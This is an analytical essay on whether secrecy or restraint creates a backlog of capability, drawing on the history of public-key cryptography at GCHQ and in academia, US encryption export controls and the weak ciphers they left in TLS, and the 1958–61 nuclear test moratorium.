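The recipient chooses two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get the modulus, 55. The recipient also chooses a public exponent, 3, and publishes both 55 and 3. To find the private exponent, the recipient subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 4 × 10 = 40. The private exponent is a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and then divided by 40. Here it is 27, because 3 × 27 = 81 = 2 × 40 + 1.

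Suppose the message is the number 7. The sender raises 7 to the power 3, which gives 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The recipient raises 13 to the power 27, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 7, the original message.

An eavesdropper who knows 55, 3 and 13 could work out the private exponent from 40, but finding 40 requires the two prime factors of 55. Those are easy to find, since 55 is 5 × 11. When the primes have hundreds of digits each, multiplying them is still easy, but recovering them from the product takes an impractical amount of work.

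The keys can also be used in reverse to make a digital signature. To sign the message 7, the owner raises it to the power 27, divides by 55 and publishes the remainder, 28. Anyone can then raise 28 to the power 3, divide by 55 and get a remainder of 7, which shows that the message came from someone with the private key.

### Ellis, Cocks and Williamson

James Ellis worked in the part of GCHQ that protected British government communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* (1987), he recalled that he, like everyone else, had thought secure communication was impossible without a shared secret, until he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone. The report proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, and the two speakers would not need to exchange a secret beforehand because the recipient helped to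 hide the message.

Ellis wondered whether digital messages could be hidden in a similar way, and quickly proved that they could in principle. His secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, describes a cipher made of three enormous public tables. The recipient looks up a random number in the first table and sends the result. The sender uses that result to look up the message in the second table and sends back the entry. The recipient then recovers the message from the third table, which requires the original random number. Even for a message of about 20 letters, the tables would need about 2²⁰⁰ entries, so nobody could build them. Ellis stressed that he had shown only that such a system could exist.

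He left the practical work to colleagues who knew more number theory. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes what is essentially RSA. The main difference is that the sender raises the message to the power of the modulus rather than a separate public exponent. Cocks estimated that an eavesdropper would need about as many steps as the fourth root of the modulus, or roughly 10^25 for a 100-digit modulus. The work of encrypting grows far more slowly, as a small power of the number of digits.

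Two months later, Williamson (1974) described a scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* that sends the message across the line three times. The sender encrypts the message and sends it, the recipient adds a second layer of encryption and returns it, the sender removes the first layer and sends it back, and the recipient removes the second.

Williamson later found a simpler way for two people to create a shared key in public. Suppose everyone knows the base 2 and the modulus 11. One person secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder when 2³ is divided by 11, which is 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder for 2⁴, which is 5. The first person then raises 5 to the power 3, and the second raises 8 to the power 4. Both results leave a remainder of 4, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper sees only 8 and 5, and cannot work out the secret choices from such remainders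 when the numbers are very large.

Williamson waited until August 1976 to write this method down, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory. He had no proof that it was secure. He estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce a 1,600-bit key.

GCHQ was slow to use public-key cryptography. In an internal paper from December 1977, four years after Cocks's note, Ellis wrote that the agency was now considering possible applications and that many people feared impostors would make the method unusable. An answer on the website Cryptography Stack Exchange quotes the paper.

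### The same ideas in public

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976 and published the key exchange that November. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), issued their method in April 1977. Comparing these dates with those in Ellis's history and the original GCHQ papers shows how long each secret lasted.

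| Idea | Secret paper | Public paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA or a close variant | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Creating a key in public | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last gap is measured from Williamson's write-up, but he had the idea well before then. He found it after his January 1974 scheme, so the true gap is longer but still under three years.

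Researchers outside GCHQ also moved faster once they had the basic idea. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's proof to a practical method of encryption, while the Americans took ten months to get from the conference paper to RSA. Publication dates are only a rough guide, since Diffie and Hellman had been working on the problem before their paper appeared in June 1976. Still, the paper let any mathematician try to solve the problem, while Ellis could ask only his colleagues.

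The academics also found things that GCHQ had missed. Ellis acknowledged that nobody in the secret world had anticipated a family of ciphers that Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle presented in 1977, though these turned out to be weak. Digital signatures, which appeared in the title of the MIT paper, mattered more. They offered an answer to the problem of impostors that was troubling GCHQ the same year.

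The rediscovery does not seem to have come from a leak. *Keeping Secrets* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel invention.

### American attempts at restraint

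The NSA had held a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States since the early 1950s. Kahn writes in *Cryptology Goes Public* (1979) that the only cryptologists outside the agency were a few hundred hobbyists who solved puzzles. Then banks and computer companies began to need ciphers to protect their data, and university researchers became interested.

The NSA missed an early chance to intervene. It reviewed grant applications for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic research, and approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to an internal agency history, Rivest's proposal was so general that the NSA "did not spot the threat".

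In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on related work. Meyer warned that publishing such research might break arms export laws, which covered ciphers as well as weapons. He gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. According to Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), a Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

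MIT temporarily stopped mailing its report on RSA. Corrigan-Gibbs writes that the inventors received 7,000 requests for it. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that he thought publishing was legal, but that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay the fine or go to jail for him. At the symposium that October, Hellman presented the papers of his students Merkle and Steve Pohlig while they stood beside him, because a professor was in a better position to fight a court case. The government did nothing, and MIT resumed its mailings.

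The government had firmer legal grounds for stopping patents. In 1978 the Patent Office used the Invention Secrecy Act to order George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to keep a cipher device secret. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for a voice scrambler they hoped to sell for about $100. Both cases caused a public outcry. The government withdrew Davida's order in June, about two months after he received it, and Nicolai's in October.

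The NSA's director argued that Davida would have faced no secrecy order if he had published in an academic journal instead of seeking a patent. The law on secrecy orders therefore did little to restrain academics, who usually want to publish, and could even encourage them to publish sooner.

That director was Bobby Ray Inman, a navy admiral who had taken over on the day Meyer wrote the letter. An internal panel gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers to cooperate. Inman first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret even if a private citizen produces it. The NSA's history calls the bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free trade from military restrictions, and President Carter's administration wanted to protect academic freedom. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a series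 of secret lectures for new NSA staff, adds that the public did not see ciphers as a danger comparable to nuclear weapons.

Inman also tried to use research funding as leverage. In 1980 he told the NSF that publishing the likely results of new projects by Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and he invited both men to discuss NSA funding instead. The NSF funded them anyway. It required Adleman to submit any results that might need to be secret and to delay publication for up to sixty days. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different ones. Boak thought the threat of withdrawing money had little force, because most officials who awarded grants came from universities and sympathised with the researchers.

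### How voluntary review worked

Inman was the first NSA director to argue the agency's case in public. He gave interviews, made a speech and visited researchers in California. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and administrators to look for a compromise. Its members included Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer.

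The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearance and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It instead proposed a voluntary trial in which authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any requests for changes or delay, explained as far as possible. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply. Only Davida voted against the proposal, fearing that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

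By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under this system. It objected to two, and the parties reached an agreement in both cases. Wallerstein describes a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the NSA may have seen about half of their work. The agency's remaining worry was that a single paper with a radical breakthrough might escape review.

Accounts differ on how long the system lasted. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" after about a decade, as the uses of cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to academic research. Perhaps the rules stayed in place after most authors had stopped following them. Either way, the system was too mild to have created much of a backlog.

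### What the NSA feared and what happened

The NSA's main fear was that foreign governments would learn from American research and improve their ciphers, and that the United States would lose intelligence as a result. Boak considered it less likely, but possible, that academics would publish methods for breaking American ciphers. Replacing those ciphers would be slow. Some American machines still in use around 1980 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing new ones to last until 2030.

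Kahn doubted that foreign governments were so quick to react. Japan kept its main diplomatic cipher in 1941 after receiving a clear report that the Americans had broken it. In 1960 two NSA employees defected to Moscow and named countries whose codes the agency could read, and several of those countries did not change their codes. Cheap electronics had also let more governments obtain excellent cipher machines, so the NSA would have lost some intelligence even if academics had published nothing.

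The researchers argued that secrecy had its own dangers. Hellman told Stanford's lawyer that businesses now relied on computers and needed protection they had not needed in the 1940s. He had tried to avoid sensitive subjects, but NSA staff would not tell him which subjects these were. Davida pointed out that useful results could come from mathematicians with no interest in ciphers. The obvious example was complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve, which he considered impossible to control.

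Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage had been smaller than he had feared. Foreign governments and companies adopted the new methods slowly, so the NSA lost less traffic than it had projected. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Boak had noticed the same weak demand in 1981, when few customers were buying even the government's own approved cipher. Inman's view carries some weight because he had led the effort to restrain the research and had good reason to look for harm. But he was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier, and outsiders cannot check what the NSA was able to read.

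Inman had also changed his mind about the larger danger. He said he would now want to know how quickly researchers could make strong ciphers available, and he cited the theft of F-35 fighter jet designs as an example of the harm poor computer security can do. If he is right, holding back cryptography reduced safety in one respect while protecting it in another.

Hellman regretted how he had made his decision. He said he had followed his ego instead of asking what was right, and that he recognised the same mistake in a film about the scientists who built the atomic bomb. He would still have done most of what he did, but he thought the invention "could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

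### Open research before and after 1981

If American restraint had created a backlog, open research should have sped up after the confrontation ended in voluntary review. Research was certainly growing. In August 1981, four years after Meyer's warning, the IEEE held a three-day workshop on secure communications in Santa Barbara. Its talks, listed in the bibliography DBLP, ranged from bank-card security to flipping a coin by telephone. In 1994 an article in issue 126 of *Cryptolog*, the NSA's internal magazine, referred to the "ever-increasing mathematical sophistication" of cryptographers outside the agency.

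None of this shows a change of pace. Wallerstein's estimate of fewer than 100 papers a year covers only one point in time, and testing for a change would require yearly counts from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s. Even those would be hard to interpret, because the field had started from almost nothing and companies were becoming more interested in it. Growth had also begun before the compromise. Kahn described an "information explosion" in 1979, and a 1981 study for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found that civilian research was progressing despite the government's restrictions, so researchers had little to catch up on.

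### Why the release of 1997 changed so little

GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for nearly 28 years, but the public lacked the central idea for only about six of those years and a practical method for three or four. Outsiders could build on the idea from 1976, and by 1997 they had gone far beyond the British papers. The release of those papers that year corrected the history of the subject and gave Ellis, Cocks and Williamson some credit, although Ellis had died shortly before.

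Any burst from a backlog would therefore have come in 1976, when Diffie and Hellman published, rather than in 1997. Computers had become cheaper since 1970, and many researchers were ready to use the idea. The rapid growth that Kahn described is consistent with a backlog, but it fits at least as well with an ordinary new field, where one striking idea attracts talented people just as businesses begin to need the results. Open research had no earlier trend to return to, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

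Independent rediscovery was likely because the ingredients were public. RSA needs only old number theory and a computer. Williamson had to rely on published work in complexity theory to judge whether his method was secure, and he regretted that he lacked the background to follow it. Academic mathematicians were better placed than he was. A government that hides one idea but leaves all the related research public should expect to lose the secret within years.

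Other secret ideas may be harder to rediscover. Ellis explained that agencies normally reveal such work only when secrecy no longer benefits them, so the public mostly learns of discoveries that have already lost their value as secrets. GCHQ did not publish Ellis's original papers until 2016, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. If the agencies hold an important idea that nobody outside has rediscovered, releasing it could still set off a burst of new work, but they are least likely to release an idea of that kind.

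## Encryption export controls and the weak ciphers they left behind

The American government never gained legal control over cryptography research, but it could decide which products left the country. Until 2000, its export rules kept strong encryption out of most American software sold abroad, though people inside the United States could use any cipher they liked. Because the rules restricted only exports, ending them released few ideas that the world did not already have. But in 2015, more than a third of the web servers that browsers trusted still accepted the weak ciphers that programmers had built to satisfy the rules.

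### Munitions and short keys

After the Second World War, armies and governments were almost the only buyers of cipher machines, so the State Department listed encryption as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why this status hurt civilian trade. (Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from looser rules.) Every export needed its own licence, which named the product and the final customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and a manufacturer that sold through dealers often didn't know who the final customer would be. The law also required officials to refuse any export they thought unwise, even when the buyer could get the same thing from a foreign supplier.

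In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quicker export approval for products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A key of 40 bits, or binary digits, has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Diffie and Landau estimate that an attacker using a 1992 personal computer could have tried them all in about a month.

Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. The government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), from 1977, has 56-bit keys. Trying them all takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long as trying all 40-bit keys, which is about 5,500 years on the same computer. Trying all 128-bit keys takes 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as long as trying all 40-bit keys, which is far beyond any computer.

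Web browsers use RSA or a similar method to agree on a key with a website, then use that key in an ordinary cipher to protect the data. RSA needs much longer keys than the ordinary cipher, because factoring the public modulus is far easier than trying every possible key. Export versions could use RSA keys of at most 512 bits. Researchers first factored a number of that size in 1999, and by 2015 doing so cost about $100, according to the security news site Threatpost (2016).

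The export rules affected encryption inside the United States even though they did not restrict it there. Most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* points out, and officials used this reluctance to influence what Americans could buy. Diffie and Landau add that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a stronger version at home would have shown its foreign customers that theirs was inferior.

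### What officials hoped to gain

President Clinton made the official case for export controls in a November 1996 order, quoted in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). He said that encryption used abroad could damage national security and foreign policy and help international criminals who threatened American citizens. He argued that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from other countries, and that the government could not discuss those foreign products in public or in court without revealing secrets.

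Diffie and Landau's description of how interception works makes the official position more plausible, though it looks like a way to avoid the question of what a ban achieves if the customer can buy from someone else. Listening equipment has to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second. When few people use encryption, an encrypted message stands out and the equipment records it. When many people use it, even with weak keys, the equipment can't identify which messages matter, and recording all of them would fill the available storage. The NSA therefore had reason to delay the general use of encryption, even if it could not stop a determined foreign government from obtaining a good cipher.

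Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, yet they judge that the policy prevented widespread use of encryption for forty of its fifty years. Outsiders cannot know how much useful intelligence this produced.

The government also tried to get a permanent way to read encrypted messages. In 1992 AT&T announced a phone that would encrypt calls with DES. The following April the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which had a stronger 80-bit cipher but required federal agencies to hold a copy of each key. The National Research Council reports that virtually all written public comments opposed the plan. The government adopted the standard anyway, and few people bought products that used it.

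Officials defended such plans by pointing to terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. According to Diffie and Landau, this justification shifted the proposals to suit the police, who wanted to read particular suspects' messages with a court order, rather than the intelligence agencies, who wanted to search large volumes of traffic unnoticed. Over the decade, the intelligence agencies put less effort into defending the controls.

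### How the controls ended

Software was much harder to stop at a border than a cipher machine. In the early 1990s the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not object.

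Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code of a new cipher on the internet. He argued that requiring a licence for this violated his right to free speech, and he won in a district court and again on appeal in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed its rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. The courts put pressure on the government but never settled whether the controls were constitutional.

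At the end of 1996 the Commerce Department took over most encryption exports from the State Department. Its new rule did not cover source code printed in a book, but still covered the same code on a disk. The rule also let companies export products with 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. Companies had to show every six months that they were keeping to their development plans.

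Congress was also pushing to relax the controls. In 1999 a bill to do so passed all five House committees with authority over it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that a Senate committee approved another. In September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau note that Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley. They also attribute the change to the growth of the internet, the spread of free software written jointly by programmers in many countries, and the military's wish to buy commercial products with good security.

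*Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a Bureau of Export Administration rule that took effect on 14 January that year, let companies sell encryption with keys of any length to foreign individuals and businesses after a technical review. Companies could ship after 30 days if they heard nothing. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence unless the product counted as retail, and the embargo on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained. Anyone who published free source code online needed only to notify the government.

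| Date | Change for American exporters |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Quick approval for two ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits |
| December 1996 | Up to 56 bits for two years, in return for work on key recovery |
| September 1998 | Up to 56 bits on easier terms |
| January 2000 | Any key length for private customers after a review |
| October 2000 | No 30-day wait, and no separate rules for government buyers, in the European Union and eight other countries |

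The last change, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* of October 2000, followed a European decision to drop controls among member states and close partners. U.S. controls ended in steps over eight years, but the step of January 2000, which removed the 56-bit limit on key length, was by far the largest.

Companies could also take that step quickly. If officials had already approved a product, the exporter could lengthen its keys and send a letter certifying that it had changed nothing else in the encryption. This was an almost pure backlog, because strong ciphers existed, programmers knew how to use them, and only the law kept companies from exporting them. But it was a backlog of sales rather than discoveries, and clearing it made customers safer.

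### Foreign products before and after

If the controls had held back encryption, it should have spread faster after 2000. The best-known evidence comes from two counts of encryption products. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated a list that the company Trusted Information Systems had kept since 1993. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) tried to repeat the count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*.

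| Date of count | Foreign products | Foreign countries | American products |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 | Not systematically updated |
| February 2016 | 546 | 54 | 304 |

The number of foreign products grew by roughly 15% a year between the first two counts, while the American rules were still in force. Schneier and colleagues conclude that the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption worldwide and only put American companies at a disadvantage. The count can't support that conclusion, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls. Only 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, definitely used ciphers stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey.

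Both the foreign and American counts were lower in 2016. The American share also fell, from 59% in 1997 to 35%, whereas a backlog of American exports should have increased it. But these declines are poor evidence against a burst, because both surveys give only lower bounds, they collected products in different ways, and very few products appear in both. Schneier and colleagues think the number fell because people anywhere can now download the same software, so the world needs fewer separate products. A count also gives a hobbyist's program as much weight as a browser with hundreds of millions of users, and it misses much of the encryption inside products that people buy for other reasons.

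The surveys show that skilled people outside the United States kept working throughout the export controls, so there is no sign that the field sat idle until the controls ended. Swiss researchers had designed a 128-bit cipher called IDEA by 1991, and at least 54 foreign products used it in 1999. Experts from many countries were already helping to choose a successor to DES, and the winner came from outside the United States.

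### Browsers, banks and the RSA patent

A determined buyer could get strong encryption in the 1990s, but most people used whatever came with their browser. German banks that wanted to offer online banking found the encryption in the export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers too weak. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold them software that added stronger encryption. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking, according to a report by Commerce Department advisers quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Baltimore Technologies, based in London, sold a program that passed traffic from a 40-bit browser through its own 128-bit software.

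These workarounds reduced the backlog before the controls ended. The government also reduced it by making special arrangements for banks, medical users and online merchants before the 2000 rule. The customers who most urgently needed strong encryption were therefore among the least likely to still be waiting for it.

Adoption elsewhere was slow. In 2000 Diffie and Landau called the encrypted share of the world's communications "minuscule". In 2015 Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues scanned the million most popular web domains and found that about 539,000 offered HTTPS, which encrypts web connections (*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, 2019). Nearly half still had no encryption, although the law had allowed it for the whole period.

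The controls cannot have been the only barrier. Diffie and Landau mention two others, the technical difficulty of adding encryption to communication systems and the weak incentive to pay for it. The incentive is weak because most of the cost comes at the start, long before nearly everyone uses encryption and most of the benefit appears. Both problems remained after the controls were relaxed in January 2000.

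These figures are too far apart in time to show whether the spread of strong encryption changed pace in 2000. That would take yearly measurements of its use on the web from the mid-1990s onwards, and even a clear change would have several possible causes. Online shopping and banking were growing quickly. The American patent on RSA also expired in September 2000, eight months after the new rule, so American programmers could now use the method without paying for a licence. A comparison with software written abroad, where neither the patent nor the American export rules had bound local programmers, might separate these causes. If strong encryption spread at the same speed there, the growth of the web probably mattered more than either legal change.

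### FREAK and Logjam

The effect on safety is much clearer. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a cipher that both support. In the 1990s, a customer abroad might have a browser that supported only export-grade ciphers, which were deliberately weakened. SSL and its successor TLS, the standards for secure web connections, therefore included weak ciphers alongside strong ones, and websites accepted both to avoid turning customers away.

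On 3 March 2015, researchers in Paris announced FREAK, an attack that exploited bugs in many browsers and servers' continued support for the weak ciphers. An attacker who controlled the connection could make a browser accept a 512-bit RSA key if the server still offered one, then break the key and read or alter the traffic. Continued support had seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer asked for these ciphers. The browsers at risk included Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome on Android.

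Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) tracked the servers that accepted export-grade RSA, using daily scans of the internet.

| Servers offering HTTPS | 3 March 2015 | Later scan |
|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

Slides from a talk that June, which the French computer-security association OSSIR (2015) published, list the website of the NSA among the vulnerable ones.

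Two months after FREAK, Adrian and colleagues announced Logjam, a similar attack on the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had invented. This time the flaw was in the TLS standard itself, so even a browser that followed it correctly was at risk. The attack worked against 8.4% of the popular sites that offered HTTPS, or about 45,000 sites, and 3.4% of all servers with trusted certificates. Most of these servers used one of two 512-bit numbers. After a week of calculations for one number, an attacker could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

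The export rules had stopped requiring weak ciphers 15 years earlier. Servers still supported them so that old browsers could connect, and often because nobody had checked for them. Many versions of Apache, a widely used web server, came with the more common of the two numbers built in, so an operator could run an export-grade cipher without having chosen it. David Adrian, who worked on the scans, told Threatpost that the researchers had not expected to find anyone still supporting such ciphers.

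Many operators fixed the problem quickly once they knew about it. By August 2016 only about 1% of servers accepted the export-grade key exchange behind Logjam. A third attack, DROWN, exploited servers that still supported a version of SSL from 1995. It affected 33% of servers when researchers announced it in March 2016 and still affected 16% five months later, because old software on a forgotten machine is harder to find than a cipher in a list of settings.

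There is evidence of a widespread weakness, but the known damage is small. Adrian thought criminals had probably not used any of the three attacks, though governments might have used FREAK. He worried more about the following five to ten years, as the cost of the attacks fell.

Some of the weakness would probably have existed without export controls, since operators are slow to remove any old cipher. Adrian and colleagues found a larger problem with 1,024-bit numbers, which no export rule had required. They estimated that a government able to do the calculations for one common 1,024-bit number could eavesdrop on about 18% of popular HTTPS sites. But the weakest options existed only because of the export rules. The rules also made the standards more complicated, which gave programmers more chances to make mistakes. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian (2016) argues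 that the rules weakened the design of the standards so much that they now directly harm people who use modern ciphers.

The harm came from habits that engineers adopted under the export controls and kept afterwards. This differs from the danger in the backlog argument, because no rush of new capability overwhelmed the people responsible for security, and the release of strong encryption in 2000 improved safety. A limit on strength gives companies a reason to design weak versions of their products, which other people's systems then have to work with. A ban on encryption products would have left less of this harm behind, because companies would have had no reason to design weak versions they couldn't sell.

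The timing of the export controls made the problem worse. Engineers released the early versions of SSL in 1995 and 1996 and standardised TLS in 1999, as people were starting to shop and bank on the web. If the United States had dropped its limits in 1994, the designers would have had little reason to include export-grade ciphers in any of these protocols.

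## The burst of nuclear tests after the moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Of all the historical cases, the nuclear test moratorium fits the backlog argument best. It stopped testing, a step in the middle of weapons development, whereas American export rules let companies develop strong ciphers and stopped only their sale abroad. From November 1958 to August 1961 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded no nuclear weapons, but their laboratories went on designing them. The Soviet Union then set off 59 in four months.

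### A halt without a treaty

Time magazine traced the moratorium to worldwide alarm about radioactive contamination from the tests. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its tests, which put great political pressure on the United States. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva.

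*An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) gives the fullest history of what followed. William Ogle led the test division at Los Alamos, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. He notes that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to the date for talks but not to a moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1958 and continued until 3 November, a few days into the negotiations. All three countries then stopped testing, without a treaty or inspections. By the summer of 1961 the talks were deadlocked, mainly over how many inspections to allow and whether the Soviet Union could veto them.

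The yearly counts come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 2 |

The U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), matches these figures but counts four of the 47 tests in 1963 as joint tests with Britain. It gives many yields only as ranges, so readers cannot calculate exact yearly totals of explosive power from it.

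The United States and the Soviet Union each tested more than twice as often in 1958 as in 1957, probably because they expected a halt. They had therefore already carried out some of the tests they would otherwise have done in 1959.

France had not joined the moratorium, and it exploded its first bomb in February 1960. After France's fourth test, in April 1961, the Soviet negotiator warned that continued French testing might force his country to resume its own tests.

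### Designs waiting for a test

Developing a new nuclear weapon involves calculation, construction, a test explosion and then production. The moratorium stopped only the test explosions, much as a limit on AI training runs alone would stop only one step in building a model. Calculation and construction continued, but their results could not be tested until the moratorium ended.

Time's *The Atom* reported that American weapons scientists extracted what they could from old data and developed theories that were useless until tested. In May 1961 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, wrote that his laboratory had five devices on the shelf. It could have fired one about every two weeks with suitable sites.

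Military demands accumulated too. The Pentagon wanted to know how nuclear explosions would affect radar and electronic equipment, and how close a defensive warhead had to be to destroy an incoming one. Officers said they could hardly learn this from underground tests.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American envoy in July 1961 that his scientists were pressing him to let them test a 100-megaton bomb, which would have the explosive power of 100 million tons of TNT. He said the Soviet Union already had rockets that could lift such a bomb but still needed to test the bomb itself. A crisis over Berlin was adding to the pressure to test.

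Ogle writes that most of the experienced American test staff also stayed through the 34 months. Some specialists moved into other fields, but many found related work on a nuclear rocket (as Ogle did), on ways to detect foreign tests, or on plans to dig canals with nuclear explosions.

### Two weeks in Nevada, seven months in the Pacific

The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. American monitors counted 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. The largest, on 30 October, yielded 50 megatons. According to the foreword to Ogle's history, the pace suggests that the Soviet Union had prepared carefully while its diplomats were still negotiating.

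American officials had avoided open preparations because they feared that news of them would wreck the talks. By the end of August nobody had authorised new vertical holes in Nevada or ordered the special cable that carries measurements out of an underground explosion. Even so, the first American test took place in a Nevada tunnel on 15 September, ten days after President Kennedy announced that underground testing would resume. To make this possible, the official in charge had told the laboratories to put the schedule ahead of collecting data.

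Testing in the atmosphere took much longer to restart. The military task force at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll where the United States had carried out 43 tests, shrank from 1,000 people to about 20 during 1959. At the start of that year planners thought the atoll could be ready for tests in three months, but by August they were planning for twelve. In July 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, handed the atoll over to a missile range. When Kennedy decided to test in the atmosphere, a new task force had to assemble its own ships, aircraft and instruments and set up at Christmas Island, a British site. The Pacific series ran from April to November 1962 and included 24 bombs dropped from aircraft near the island.

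The United States thus needed two weeks to resume underground tests in Nevada and more than seven months to resume atmospheric tests in the Pacific. The detection and rocket programmes had kept the Nevada site busy, but no comparable work had kept the Pacific organisation together. Kennedy also hesitated longer over atmospheric tests for political reasons, but Ogle's account leaves little doubt that the loss of people and equipment caused much of the delay.

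Britain had stopped testing for as long as the others but hardly took part in the burst. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds in the archives that the government was very reluctant to resume and neither the armed forces nor the atomic scientists lobbied hard for it. Britain tested mainly to support the United States. A stock of untested designs makes a burst possible, but only if the government wants to test them.

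### Lost tests and better weapons

The burst looks less dramatic when the moratorium years are included. The last column shows how many tests each country would have carried out from 1959 to 1962 if it had continued at its 1958 pace.

| Country | Tests, 1955–58 | Tests, 1959–62 | Four years at the 1958 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 145 | 106 | 308 |
| Soviet Union | 65 | 138 | 136 |
| Britain | 18 | 2 | 20 |

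The Soviet Union made up its lost tests almost exactly. It averaged 8.6 tests a month from September 1961 to the end of 1962, three times its rate in 1958, and then carried out none in 1963. This pattern is consistent with full catch-up growth, although Soviet testing had roughly doubled in each of the two years before the halt and might have kept growing without it.

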